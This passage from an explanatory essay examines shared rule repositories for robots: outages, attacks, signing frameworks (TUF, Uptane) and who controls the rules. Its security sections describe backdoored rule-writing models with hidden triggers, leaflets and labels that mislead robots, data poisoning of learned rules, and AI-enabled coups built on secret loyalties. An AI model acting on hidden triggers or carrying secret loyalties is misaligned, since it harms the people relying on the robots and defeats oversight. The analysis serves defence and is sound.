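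Hospitals could keep another copy of the rules on their own server. In *On Distributed Knowledge Bases for Small-Batch Assembly*, Stenmark, Malec and colleagues (2013) proposed adding a local server in each factory to the central knowledge server they and their partners had built for industrial robots. This was meant to deal with some of the problems of a distributed system. The local server holds information that matters only on that site, such as tool calibration, and exchanges general knowledge with the central server. A hospital server would keep lookups working if the internet connection failed, but not if the hospital's own network did.

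Some of the knowledge in the factory system was close to behavioural rules. It included limits for contact between robots and people, and a safety controller could look up how fast a robot may move when a particular part of someone's body is near its tool. A robot needs that speed limit at once, so it has to be stored on the robot before the person arrives. Extra copies protect against a broken server or cable, but not against a wrong limit, since every server copies the mistake.

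### Thousands of questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had the right rule for dark traffic lights, which is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm their decisions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for replies in streets that were already jammed.

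SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account based on a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and crews had trouble reaching fires, including the one at the substation. At the hearing, Waymo would not disclose how many remote operators it had per car, so outsiders can't calculate how understaffed it was.

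Assistants who keep up easily on a normal day can quickly fall behind when one event causes many requests at once. Suppose they can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises that to 50, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After an hour, 1,800 robots are waiting, and the next one must wait 90 minutes. Even if requests then immediately drop back to 10 a minute, the assistants need three hours to clear the queue. Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait after an hour to 15 minutes, which is still far too long for a robot waiting in a doorway.

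Since the questions are nearly all the same, one answer could serve for most of them. After a few confirmations, an assistant could publish a temporary rule, such as "until eight o'clock, treat dark signals in this district as four-way stops without asking". As a similar remedy, Waymo began sending its whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the hearing that it now sorts problems by urgency. However, with a shared answer, fewer people check individual junctions, so if the answer is wrong for an unusual junction, every car that arrives there gets it wrong.

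The San Francisco overload affected the human support behind the cars, not a store of rules. A repository would face a similar surge whenever an unfamiliar event set off missing-rule requests across a fleet. It would face another after an outage if 10,000 robots tried to reconnect in the same second. Engineers can easily prevent the reconnection surge by having each robot wait a random time first. Spread over ten minutes, the reconnections would average about 17 a second.

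### Stopping in the middle of the road

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

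The cars probably lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and defaulted to stopping on the spot. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives this as the cause and adds that several following vehicles ran into the stationary taxis. TechNode (2026) reports a similar view from industry analysts, who suspected that the stop mechanism did not allow for large numbers of cars stopping at once. Baidu had not published the cause or its corrections by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

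If that explanation is right, each car did what its designers intended. One taxi stopped in a lane is a nuisance, but a hundred stopped at once block a city's ring roads, and each makes it harder for staff to reach the others. Designers who choose a default behaviour for a single robot need to consider what happens if every robot does it at the same time.

Loss of contact does not by itself make a robot's situation dangerous. The robot can still see, brake and read its copy of the rules. It could respond in steps:

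1. While its copy is valid, it carries on, but avoids tasks that need a person's approval.
2. When the copy expires, it finishes or safely sets down what it is carrying and goes to the nearest permitted stopping place.
3. It stops on the spot only if it can no longer sense its surroundings or control its movement, or if moving would be more dangerous than staying.

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. That worked because the company could still reach the cars. A robot that has lost contact can't receive such an instruction, so it needs to have one stored on board already.

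The final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, required an automated car to find a reasonable course of action with its own onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to the same article by 凤凰网科技. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the government released the standard in August and that it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Around the time of the release, Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan after a four-month suspension over a failure that lasted one evening. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) names the districts as the development zone, Caidian and Hanyang.

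### When the store closes for good

Moxie was a $799 companion robot for children. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. The robot needed the company's cloud services, so Embodied expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). The company offered refunds only to people who had bought the robot in the previous 30 days, Latin Times (2024) reports. It also said it was "exploring options" to keep the robots running for as long as possible, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*.

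One of those cloud services, KidFilter, worked somewhat like a rule repository with a guard. It checked that each conversation met set conditions and kept to topics suitable for children, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss*. The language models that produced the robot's speech also ran in the cloud, so losing the cloud would stop both the filter and the speech. That would be sad for the child but safe, because the robot could not speak unfiltered. A delivery robot that plans its actions on board and fetches only its rules from outside is less safe, because it can keep driving after the rules are gone. The closure of the Holesky test network raised the same problem for OpenMind's documented design.

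If the company running the repository closes, a hospital's local copy helps at first. But nobody corrects the copy after that, so its rules slowly go out of date and permissions with expiry dates lapse one after another. To keep its robots running safely, the hospital would need the right to use the rules, the software to serve them, and someone competent to take over as rule owner. It has to settle these points in the purchase contract, because a company that has run out of money has few staff left to arrange a handover.

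Stenmark and colleagues raised this worry about shared knowledge for factory robots in 2013. They valued a central store because updates would be immediately available to all users worldwide. But they asked who would guarantee access "in all circumstances", which they said depended on the provider's business model. They also doubted whether knowledge from unknown contributors would be reliable and whether contributions from different companies would be consistent. They pointed out that a setting that works at one site may be useless at another, and that a contributor might upload false values on purpose. Manufacturers were also wary of sharing their know-how because it is their main source of profit.

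Stenmark and colleagues were most concerned about legal responsibility when many parties contribute to a repository. If a robot injures someone because of a value that another factory uploaded, it is unclear how to hold the uploader accountable. They thought responsibility was easier to settle when a company sells a service to robots, because customers know whom to hold accountable. Embodied's customers knew which company was accountable, but it was closing, and most of them could not get their money back.

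## How can attackers corrupt the repository, and what stops them?

An attacker can tamper with rules on their way to the robots, or trick the rule owner into publishing a bad one. Good defences against tampering already exist, because software companies need them to protect their updates. Trickery is harder to stop because the owner issues the bad rule, so every robot recognizes it as genuine.

### Where an attacker can get in

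An attacker who breaks into the server can edit every rule stored on it. One who controls only the hospital's network can still alter, delay or block rules in transit. Someone who steals a robot's secret key can connect another machine in its place and send reports in its name. Even without a key, anyone who can arrange what a robot sees can partly influence the rules that result from its reports. An insider with permission to publish can corrupt the repository without breaking in.

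The language model that drafts rules is another weak point. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes research on hidden triggers in robots that use AI models to plan. The researchers also built PROTEA, which is meant to detect unsafe plans before a robot carries them out. A rule-writing model with a hidden trigger might draft sound rules for months, then draft an unsafe one when a situation description contains the trigger.

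An attacker who changed the cylinder rule from "do not touch it" to "carry it to the nearest lift" would send robots to the leak. Deleting the whole rule is less dangerous if robots stop when they find no rule, but deleting only the exception for patients' oxygen would make them stop at bedsides. An attacker could also replay an old version that the owner once issued, such as the draft with the mistaken "or". Flooding the repository with requests would not change the rules, but it would make the real reports hard to find.

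An attacker can corrupt the repository as effectively by adding a rule as by changing one. If robots search by text similarity, an added rule that repeated the wording of a typical corridor description would get a similarity score of almost 1 and rank above the genuine rules. Searching by exact conditions and tags resists this attack because it would still return the ban on touching the cylinder.

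### Flaws in robots already on sale

Hardly any rule repositories are in use, so they provide little evidence, but researchers have found many security flaws in networked robots. Much of this work concerns Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the Go2, the robot dog OpenMind used.

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots encrypted their set-up messages with keys built into the software, and Makris had already published those keys. An attacker within range could take complete control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) also reports that fixed keys protected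 the configuration of Unitree's G1 humanoid. An attacker who extracts a shared key from one robot has the key for every robot in the fleet that uses it.

The flaw closest to a corrupted repository concerns firmware, the robot's built-in software. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an outsider could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026. An attacker would still have to get the altered update onto a robot, and there was no publicly documented way to do so without the owner's knowledge. The group that disclosed the flaw did not try to notify Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to such reports (AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442*, 2026). The Go2 also did not check the integrity of programs that users had created in a phone app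 before running them, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026).

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the G1 EDU. In one, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an attacker could misuse a function for uploading knowledge to the robot to place a file where the robot would run it as a program. A robot should therefore read downloaded rules only as data and never store them where its software could execute them.

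The other starts over Bluetooth. It depended on Unitree's cloud, which gave a robot's secret key to any customer with an account, without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the check in July, before the disclosure. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread between robots, but tested this with only two robots in one room. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a newer flaw in the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 but no known attacks.

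Other companies have made similar mistakes with permissions. When the engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, his login also gave him access to almost 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, TechCentral.ie (2026) reports. Each Shark vacuum had its own digital certificate, but anyone with the certificate from one could command others in the same cloud region, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). A researcher tested this on two vacuums and counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region in a day. Shark's maker fixed the fault in its cloud, so owners didn't have to install anything. In both cases the cloud accepted valid credentials without limiting which vacuums they gave access to. The same mistake in a rule repository could let a robot that only has permission to read rules rewrite them.

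Modern Robotics also gives figures from a hackers' group's database of disclosed flaws, launched in December 2026. Of 255 records about robots, 167 described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. Researchers concentrate on machines they can afford, so these figures don't describe robots in general. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) notes that many regard Boston Dynamics' Spot as a benchmark for security. The figures also count flaws rather than attacks. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a review of 89 studies that found no major public attack on humanoid robots.

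### How The Update Framework protects a rule

The Update Framework is a published design for protecting software updates. Its developers began work in 2009, after security flaws were discovered in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install software on Linux computers. The design works for any kind of file, so a repository could use it to protect its rules.

It relies on digital signatures. The owner computes a signature from a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an attacker changes one character, the check fails. The owner signs lists that contain each rule file's size and hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Four roles share the signing:

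| Role | What it signs | Where the owner keeps the key | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that robots should trust | Offline | Continued use of a stolen key after the owner replaces it |
| Targets | The size and hash of each rule file | Offline | Altered or invented rules |
| Snapshot | The current version of every rule list | Offline | Mixtures of lists that never belonged together |
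| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with an expiry time | Online | Old lists that pass for current ones |

A robot leaves the factory with the root keys installed. When it looks for new rules, it goes through these steps:

1. It fetches any newer list of trusted keys, and accepts it only if enough holders of both the old and the new root keys have signed.
2. It fetches the timestamp, and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one.
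3. It fetches the snapshot, and rejects it if any list has gone back to an earlier version or disappeared.
4. It fetches the rule list and then the rule, and checks the rule's size and hash.

If an attacker replays the list containing the draft cylinder rule, its signature is genuine, but the robot can reject it because its version number is lower than the one the robot already has. If the attacker instead withholds the corrected list, the robot has never received a higher version number, so it has to rely on the expiry time. If timestamps last 24 hours, the robot detects within a day that something is wrong, though it still doesn't have the correction. According to the specification, anyone who controls the connection can always block updates.

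Protection against deletion is only partial. A robot detects if the pharmacy's whole rule list disappears. But if someone with the pharmacy's keys signs a new list without the cylinder rule, the robot accepts the list and treats the missing rule as an ordinary withdrawal.

Protection against old versions also conflicts with letting a robot return to its last working rules after a crash. An attacker who could make the robot crash could bring back a withdrawn rule. The robot should therefore go back at most one version, report the change, and leave out any permission the owner has withdrawn.

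The design works only if programmers implement it correctly. Vulners' advisory *GHSA-66X3-6CW3-V5GJ* describes a version of go-tuf, the framework's own software, that checked for old versions incorrectly, so an attacker could make it install outdated programs. The developers fixed this in version 0.3.0.

### Several keys for one change

The owner can require several signatures for one change. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key in a year, independently of the others. With a single key, the chance of a forged rule is 5%. If a rule needs signatures from two of three keys, the chance is

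3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The owner can also lose one key and still publish. This benefit disappears if all three keys are on the same laptop, or if the second person signs whatever the first has signed.

Requiring two signatures also slows down urgent withdrawals. The repository could instead accept one signature for replacing a permission with the default behaviour, and require two for any change that lets robots do more, including withdrawing a ban.

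Automatic rule-writing is harder to reconcile with this design. The Update Framework prohibits online keys, which programs can use to sign files without a person's involvement, for any role that decides which files a client can trust. A program that published its own rules would need an online key, and an attacker who broke into the server could use it to sign anything. The program could instead have a key valid only for the placeholder entries described earlier.

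The framework can limit a key by file name, so the owner can, for example, let the kitchen staff sign only files in the kitchen folder. It does not check what the files contain (the specification calls them "opaque"), so a rule in the kitchen folder could be about oxygen cylinders. The robot's own software has to check that a kitchen rule applies only in the kitchen and that a placeholder only invokes the default behaviour.

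### Uptane's two repositories

Uptane adapts The Update Framework to road vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It adds a director repository to the image repository, which holds all the approved software. The director repository, which is mostly automatic, looks up each vehicle in an inventory and signs a list of what that vehicle should install. A computer that performs full verification installs a file only if its details match in both repositories.

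In a hospital, the image repository would hold every approved rule, and the director would choose the ones for each robot. A thief with the director's keys could not create new rules, but could send a robot an unsuitable approved one, such as giving a weak delivery robot the bed-mover's permission to carry heavy loads. Uptane partly prevents this by having each computer compare the hardware identifier in the signed list with its own and refuse files meant for a different type of computer.

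Small computers may skip the image repository and check only the director's list. Uptane's guidance warns that an attacker with the director's signing key and a way to reach the vehicle's internal network could install malicious software on these computers. The guard needs the full check more than any other part, even if it runs on a cheap processor where engineers might be tempted to skip it.

Expiry times depend on the clock, so Uptane also requires a secure source of time. If an attacker could set a robot's clock back by a week, an expired list would look valid. Each computer signs a report of what it has installed. The report includes a number that changes every time, so nobody can replay an old one. A rule owner could use these reports to find the robots that still lack a corrected rule.

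Uptane assumes that an attacker may control either repository, but not both. That is reasonable only if different people run them with different passwords.

### A valid signature on a bad rule

A signature proves who issued a rule and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the rule is safe. If the owner had approved the draft cylinder rule, it would have passed every check described so far and stopped robots at patients' bedsides. CrowdStrike's faulty update would have passed too, because the company issued it. Uptane's standard excludes from its scope malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the process that produces the software.

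An attacker doesn't need to steal a key if they can get a bad rule approved, and automatic rule-writing makes that easier. In an ordinary system, someone who stages a scene in a corridor fools only one robot. But if that robot reports the scene and a model writes a rule from it, the rule can mislead the whole fleet.

A demonstration in Taiwan showed that text in a scene can mislead a robot. The security company VicOne had trained a robot dog to raise its fists at a picture of a boxer and make a heart shape at a picture of a smiling woman. When researchers placed a leaflet with bold text about combat in front of the smiling woman, the dog raised its fists, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. This was a single stage demonstration by a company that sells robot security. OpenMind's dog had ignored a phone that showed the words "bite me", but an attacker can try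 many leaflets and needs only one to work.

Suppose someone puts a hissing cylinder in the corridor with a label that reads "empty, safe to move". RuleGraph, described earlier, hides the user's instruction from the model that writes the rules, but the label is part of the scene. If the robot includes the label in the situation description, the model may write an exception for cylinders with such labels. The robot should at least mark which parts of the description are text it has read, so that the model doesn't mistake a claim on a label for a fact. A safer policy is to let staged or unverified scenes lead only to stricter rules, and to require a person's approval for every exception.

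Stricter rules can do harm too. Someone who repeatedly staged leaks outside the pharmacy could get the corridor closed to robots.

Attackers can also mislead programs that learn from results by feeding them skewed data, which is harder to notice. IRON drops a traffic rule if breaking it seldom causes a collision. In the earlier example, ten breaches with three collisions gave a necessity reward of 0.46. If an attacker's cars broke the same rule another 20 times when the road was clear, the reward would fall to 6 / (6 + 27) = 0.18. That is below IRON's limit of 0.2, so IRON would discard a useful rule if the attacker kept this up. False reviews could similarly distort the fitness score in *Silicon Language*, where one fake review of −1 would lower the earlier packet's score from 0.115 to −0.26.

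### Limits on contributors

Limiting how much each robot can contribute means an attacker must take over more robots to have the same effect. If an attacker took over 100 of the 10,000 robots in the earlier example and had each send one request a second, they would add 8.64 million requests a day, 13 times the normal load. With a daily limit of 200 requests per robot, about three times the usual number, they could add only 20,000, about 3% of the normal load.

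The limit is useless if an attacker can invent robots, so each robot needs its own key in a secure chip, and the repository has to check that key. The sample code for ERC-7777 omits this check. Even with the check, an attacker who exploits a flaw that spreads from robot to robot can control many genuine robots with valid keys. The owner could therefore require matching reports from several hospitals, and from more than one manufacturer's robots, before a program publishes anything automatically.

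The owner should count independent reports when deciding whether to automate a rule, but not when deciding which reports people read. Only one robot may report a real leak, so a single report of serious danger should go straight to a person.

### Public logs

A public log is a list of published rules that anyone can read and that the owner can only add to. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match and anyone with a copy can detect it. Robots refuse any rule that isn't in the log, so a thief with enough keys could still publish a bad rule but couldn't send it secretly to one hospital.

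The log helps only if somebody watches it. A hospital could run a program that alerts staff to every new permission, or to any rule signed when none of the signers were at work.

Attackers can also read published corrections. Uptane's list of attackers' goals includes comparing two versions of a program to find which weakness the newer one fixes. A correction to the cylinder rule would similarly reveal how robots that haven't installed it behave. For urgent corrections, the owner could log only the hash at first and publish the text once most of the fleet has installed the correction.

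### A minimum that no download can weaken

If every other defence fails, a fixed set of limits on the robot can still contain the damage. The robot combines each downloaded number with its own and uses the more cautious one:

speed limit = the lower of the local and downloaded limits

distance from people = the greater of the local and downloaded distances

If a robot's local limits are a maximum speed of 1 metre per second and a minimum gap of 50 cm, a forged rule that allowed 3 metres per second and no gap would have no effect.

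An attacker can also make rules too strict. A downloaded speed limit of zero would pass this test and stop the whole fleet, including robots in fire doorways. The minimum must therefore also protect a few movements, such as leaving a fire doorway slowly when the way is clear.

The minimum also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Laflamme's attacks gave control of the computer that runs the G1's movement, so limits stored on that computer would have offered no protection. A separate processor between that computer and the motors could enforce them if it has its own sensors and nobody can change its settings over the network. A technician would then have to visit every robot to correct a wrong limit, which is a good reason to include only a few simple ones.

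## Who controls the rules, and what does that control allow?

A rule owner can misuse a repository without stealing a key or fooling anyone. If the owner decides that robots should stop serving one hospital, or should let a particular visitor into a closed ward, the signatures are genuine and the robots obey. The argument that this amounts to power over people has three premises and a conclusion:

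1. One editor can change how many machines behave at once.
2. The change can be quick, aimed at chosen machines or people, and hard to notice.
3. People depend on the machines or can be hurt by them.
4. Whoever controls the repository therefore has power over those people.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a repository that couldn't do this would have no purpose. But it holds only for robots that accept the change. A robot that requests version 2 of its rules by number, as in OpenMind's sample code, keeps using version 2 when the owner publishes version 3.

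The second premise contains three claims, and a change that fits one often doesn't fit another. CrowdStrike's faulty rules spread within 78 minutes, but nobody could overlook the crashes. A changed rule for one robot in one ward would be much harder to notice, but the owner would have to send that robot different rules from the other robots, and a public log could expose the difference.

How far the third premise holds depends on whether anyone else can do the robots' work. A hospital that loses six linen-carrying robots but still has porters faces an afternoon of disruption, whereas losing the robots is an emergency if they bring the medicines and the hospital has let its porters go.

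The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that people can't easily refuse the change. The owner has little power over a hospital that can reject a rule or move to another repository within a day.

### Five different powers

Control of a repository includes at least five powers, and one organization need not hold them all.

The most obvious power is writing the rules. The power to exempt someone is harder to notice, because it works without changing the rule itself. A hospital could check the ban on robots entering patients' rooms at night and find it unchanged, while a separate list of exempt users let somebody's robot in.

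A speed limit of zero is enough to switch robots off, even though it isn't a sensible rule. Refusing service is slower, because the robots keep working with rules that gradually go out of date. For example, the ERC-7777 standard by Liphardt and colleagues includes a function that ends the contract and prevents further registrations.

Finally, the owner can see the robots' queries. If 10,000 robots each look up 1,000 situations a day, the owner receives 10 million descriptions of places, objects and people each day. The owner could use these to work out which wards are full, when the pharmacy is unattended and which patients are on oxygen. The hospital can remove this power entirely by having its robots search a local copy of the rules, because they then don't send the owner this information.

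### DJI opens its no-fly zones

In 2013, the drone maker DJI introduced a system that compares a drone's position with a map of restricted zones. A drone near such a zone would warn its pilot and would not enter it (Fortune, 2015). On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced its own zones in the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned the no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones" (DJI, 2025). The app still warns pilots near airports and nuclear power plants but no longer stops them, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

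A private company clearly showed the power to write rules when it restricted most of its consumer and professional drones and later lifted the restriction, although regulators had required neither. It also chose to lift the restriction in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France a year before it did so in the United States.

DJI could also grant exemptions. A pilot with instant official permission to fly near an airport still had to apply to the company and wait for an employee to review the request and issue an unlocking licence. DJI cites the delays to rescue services as a reason for ending the arrangement. Its claim that the system was always educational and never a means of enforcement is hard to accept, because the system kept drones out of some zones until the company issued a licence.

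DJI announced this change, and pilots had to connect their app to the internet and press "Update", so the case does not support the claim that changes are quick or hidden. The company denies any political motive and reports no evidence of increased risk after the European change, though it gives no figures. The change also gave control back to pilots rather than adding to DJI's own. But people who live near an airport had benefited from the old limit, and they had no vote on introducing or removing it.

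### Stolen harvesters that would not start

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya but couldn't start the combine harvesters, because someone had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister reported this for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, relying on one unnamed contact. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) gives their account some support, reporting that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was among the stolen goods, also said the machines had been locked remotely.

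It is less clear who locked them. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, attributes the lock to the dealer, but CNN's contact didn't say who was responsible. A hospital should find out who can lock its robots before it buys them, since the maker, the dealer and the rule owner might each be able to stop the same machine.

If the account is right, a remote off switch can disable selected machines across a front line. The account doesn't show that anyone can change how a machine behaves while it is running. The lock may not have lasted, since the thieves had reportedly found consultants to help them bypass it.

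Most people would approve of this use, but the same lock would work on a paying customer's tractor. John Deere was already in a dispute with American farmers over software that stops them repairing their own machines, and DW notes that some critics feared it could disable vehicles for any reason. The Melitopol theft is evidence that the lock exists, but not that a manufacturer has used it against a customer.

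### Buses inside a mountain

Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. One was a new model from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. A photograph of one test in Newsday is dated August 14, 2025.

*Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025), published by EMTA, an association of transport authorities, reports that the manufacturer Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics. The connection used a Romanian SIM card and extended to the system that manages the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop a bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus in the tests could not receive software updates remotely.

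The only remote control Ruter found was a possible way to stop the bus. The cameras were not connected to the internet, and nobody could drive the bus remotely, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus. The Danish transport company Movia said the Norwegian experts saw this as a problem for all vehicles with such electronics, whatever their country of origin.

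Yutong called the findings "technically impossible". According to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Yutong replied that the update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that the bus operator approves every update. This doesn't fully answer Ruter's concern about the battery and power supply, because a bus stops when it loses power, even if nobody can control its brakes.

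A later review by the consulting firm EY did not settle the disagreement. It gave Movia no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk, but it relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026).

Control also depends on how the buyer arranges updates. England's roughly 600 Yutong buses receive new software in a garage, not remotely, according to a letter by the Transport Secretary summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). In Singapore, authorized staff have to update each bus in person, using a cable. The manufacturer still writes the software for both countries' buses, but it can't install anything overnight without the operator's help.

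### The American ban on foreign robots

On July 28, 2026, the American communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to a list of products that it considers a threat to national security (FCC, 2026). New models can no longer get the approval they need for import and sale. The category includes humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots that meet certain criteria (Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026)), so a foreign-made hospital delivery robot could well fall under it. The ban depends on where a robot is made, regardless of the producer's nationality.

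The ban mainly affects China, which accounted for around 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that about 15,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide that year, and that two Chinese companies, Unitree and AGIBOT, each shipped more than 5,000. If either company ran a compulsory rule repository for its robots, it would cover about a third of the world's new humanoids.

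But the ban only restricts where companies can build robots, so it doesn't limit who can edit the robots' rules. DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) explains that models the FCC has already approved can stay on sale and in use. They can also receive software updates until at least January 1, 2029, according to the notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*.

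Updates should be allowed because robots without security fixes are easier to attack. But a manufacturer could use the same channel to change a robot's behaviour, so the ban does little to limit manufacturers' power over robots already in use. Downloading rules from a foreign repository also isn't enough to bring an American-made robot under the ban.

### Robots that can't refuse an order

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought consider a much larger danger, that a few people could use AI to take over a country. Coups have always needed many soldiers and officials to carry out the plotters' orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems and robots did this work, the plotters would need far fewer people, and the risk of refusal would no longer restrain them much.

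Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them instead of to the law or the institution. Someone could secretly train a system to serve them while it appears to work normally. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than everyone else's. The first two apply directly to robots' instructions, because whoever decides which orders the robots accept in a heavily automated army can choose whom that army obeys.

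A shared rule repository would make it easier to openly program a fleet of robots to be loyal to one person or group. A plotter once had to negotiate with officers one by one, but a single entry, such as "orders from the president's office override all other rules", would apply to the whole fleet. A secret loyalty would be hard to hide in the repository because people can read the entries, whereas a loyalty trained into a model is very hard to detect. However, a plotter could write a rule that looks harmless, such as "follow instructions from verified emergency coordinators", and then control the list of coordinators.

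This argument applies to future police and armed forces that depend on robots, not to present fleets. Today's robots are too few and too weak. Hospital delivery robots could not be used to occupy a parliament, and 15,000 humanoids spread among many owners do not form an army. But governments will probably choose the control arrangements while robot forces are still small, and changing them later would be difficult.

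Armed forces may well keep separate rule stores instead of relying on one remote store, but that is a procurement choice and isn't guaranteed. Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards of this sort: AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and access and control shared among several parties.

People can also easily overestimate how often humans refuse illegal orders. Soldiers have often obeyed them, and designers could give robots a firmer rule against doing so. I think this is the best objection, but it holds only if the person giving the orders can't edit the rule.

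A robot's language model might also refuse on its own judgement, but the Google DeepMind tests give little reason to rely on this. Telling Gemini in a single line that there were no rules to follow changed many of its verdicts, though partly because of how the question was framed.

### The case for a single owner

The most important advantage of central control is speed, because one correction fixes a faulty rule for every hospital. Any remedy for its problems loses some of its advantages.

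Uniform protection matters most to those who couldn't protect themselves. A small clinic with no robotics staff gets the same cylinder rule as a teaching hospital. DJI's old no-fly zones stopped careless pilots who had never read the regulations. A hospital that controls its own rules could also exempt itself from a good rule because the rule slows deliveries.

A single owner also gives regulators someone to question. On November 9, 2026, the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over continued violations around school buses, according to The Star's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If a different owner had written each car's rules, the regulator would have had thousands of cases to investigate.

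The same inquiry shows the limits of central fixes. Waymo had sent its correction to the whole fleet a year earlier, but reports of cars passing stopped buses continued, and regulators now want to know whether the correction worked (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026)). Regulators can hold Waymo accountable because they have legal powers over it, not just because it controls the rules centrally. A rule owner in another country might not answer their questions.

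### What it costs to share control

Several arrangements can limit the owner's power. They restrict different powers, and they differ in how much speed and consistency they cost.

| Arrangement | What it limits | Cost in speed | Cost in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys shared among several organizations | Writing rules and exemptions | Each change waits for enough signatures | None |
| Independent auditors | Hidden or selective changes | Little if they check after release, possibly weeks if before | None |
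| Local vetoes | Unwanted rules and shutdowns | Each site needs time to decide | Sites gradually diverge |
| Competing repositories | Refusal of service and unfair terms | None day to day, but switching takes time | Robots in one building may follow different rules |
| Federation, in which each organization runs its own repository and exchanges rules with others | Every power of a central owner | A correction spreads only as members adopt it | Members gradually diverge |
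| Blockchain storage | Secret edits and deletions | Depends on who may change the contract | None, unless the network splits |

The earlier calculation for shared keys concerned theft. Splitting the keys among separate organizations also restrains the owner, but the holders have to be available. Suppose a hospital group, a robot maker, a nurses' association, a patients' group and a regulator each hold one key, and each has a 70% chance of responding within an hour. A withdrawal that needs three of the five signatures has an 84% chance of getting them in that time. If it needs all five, the chance drops to 17%. Even with shared keys, whoever runs the servers still controls queries and can refuse service.

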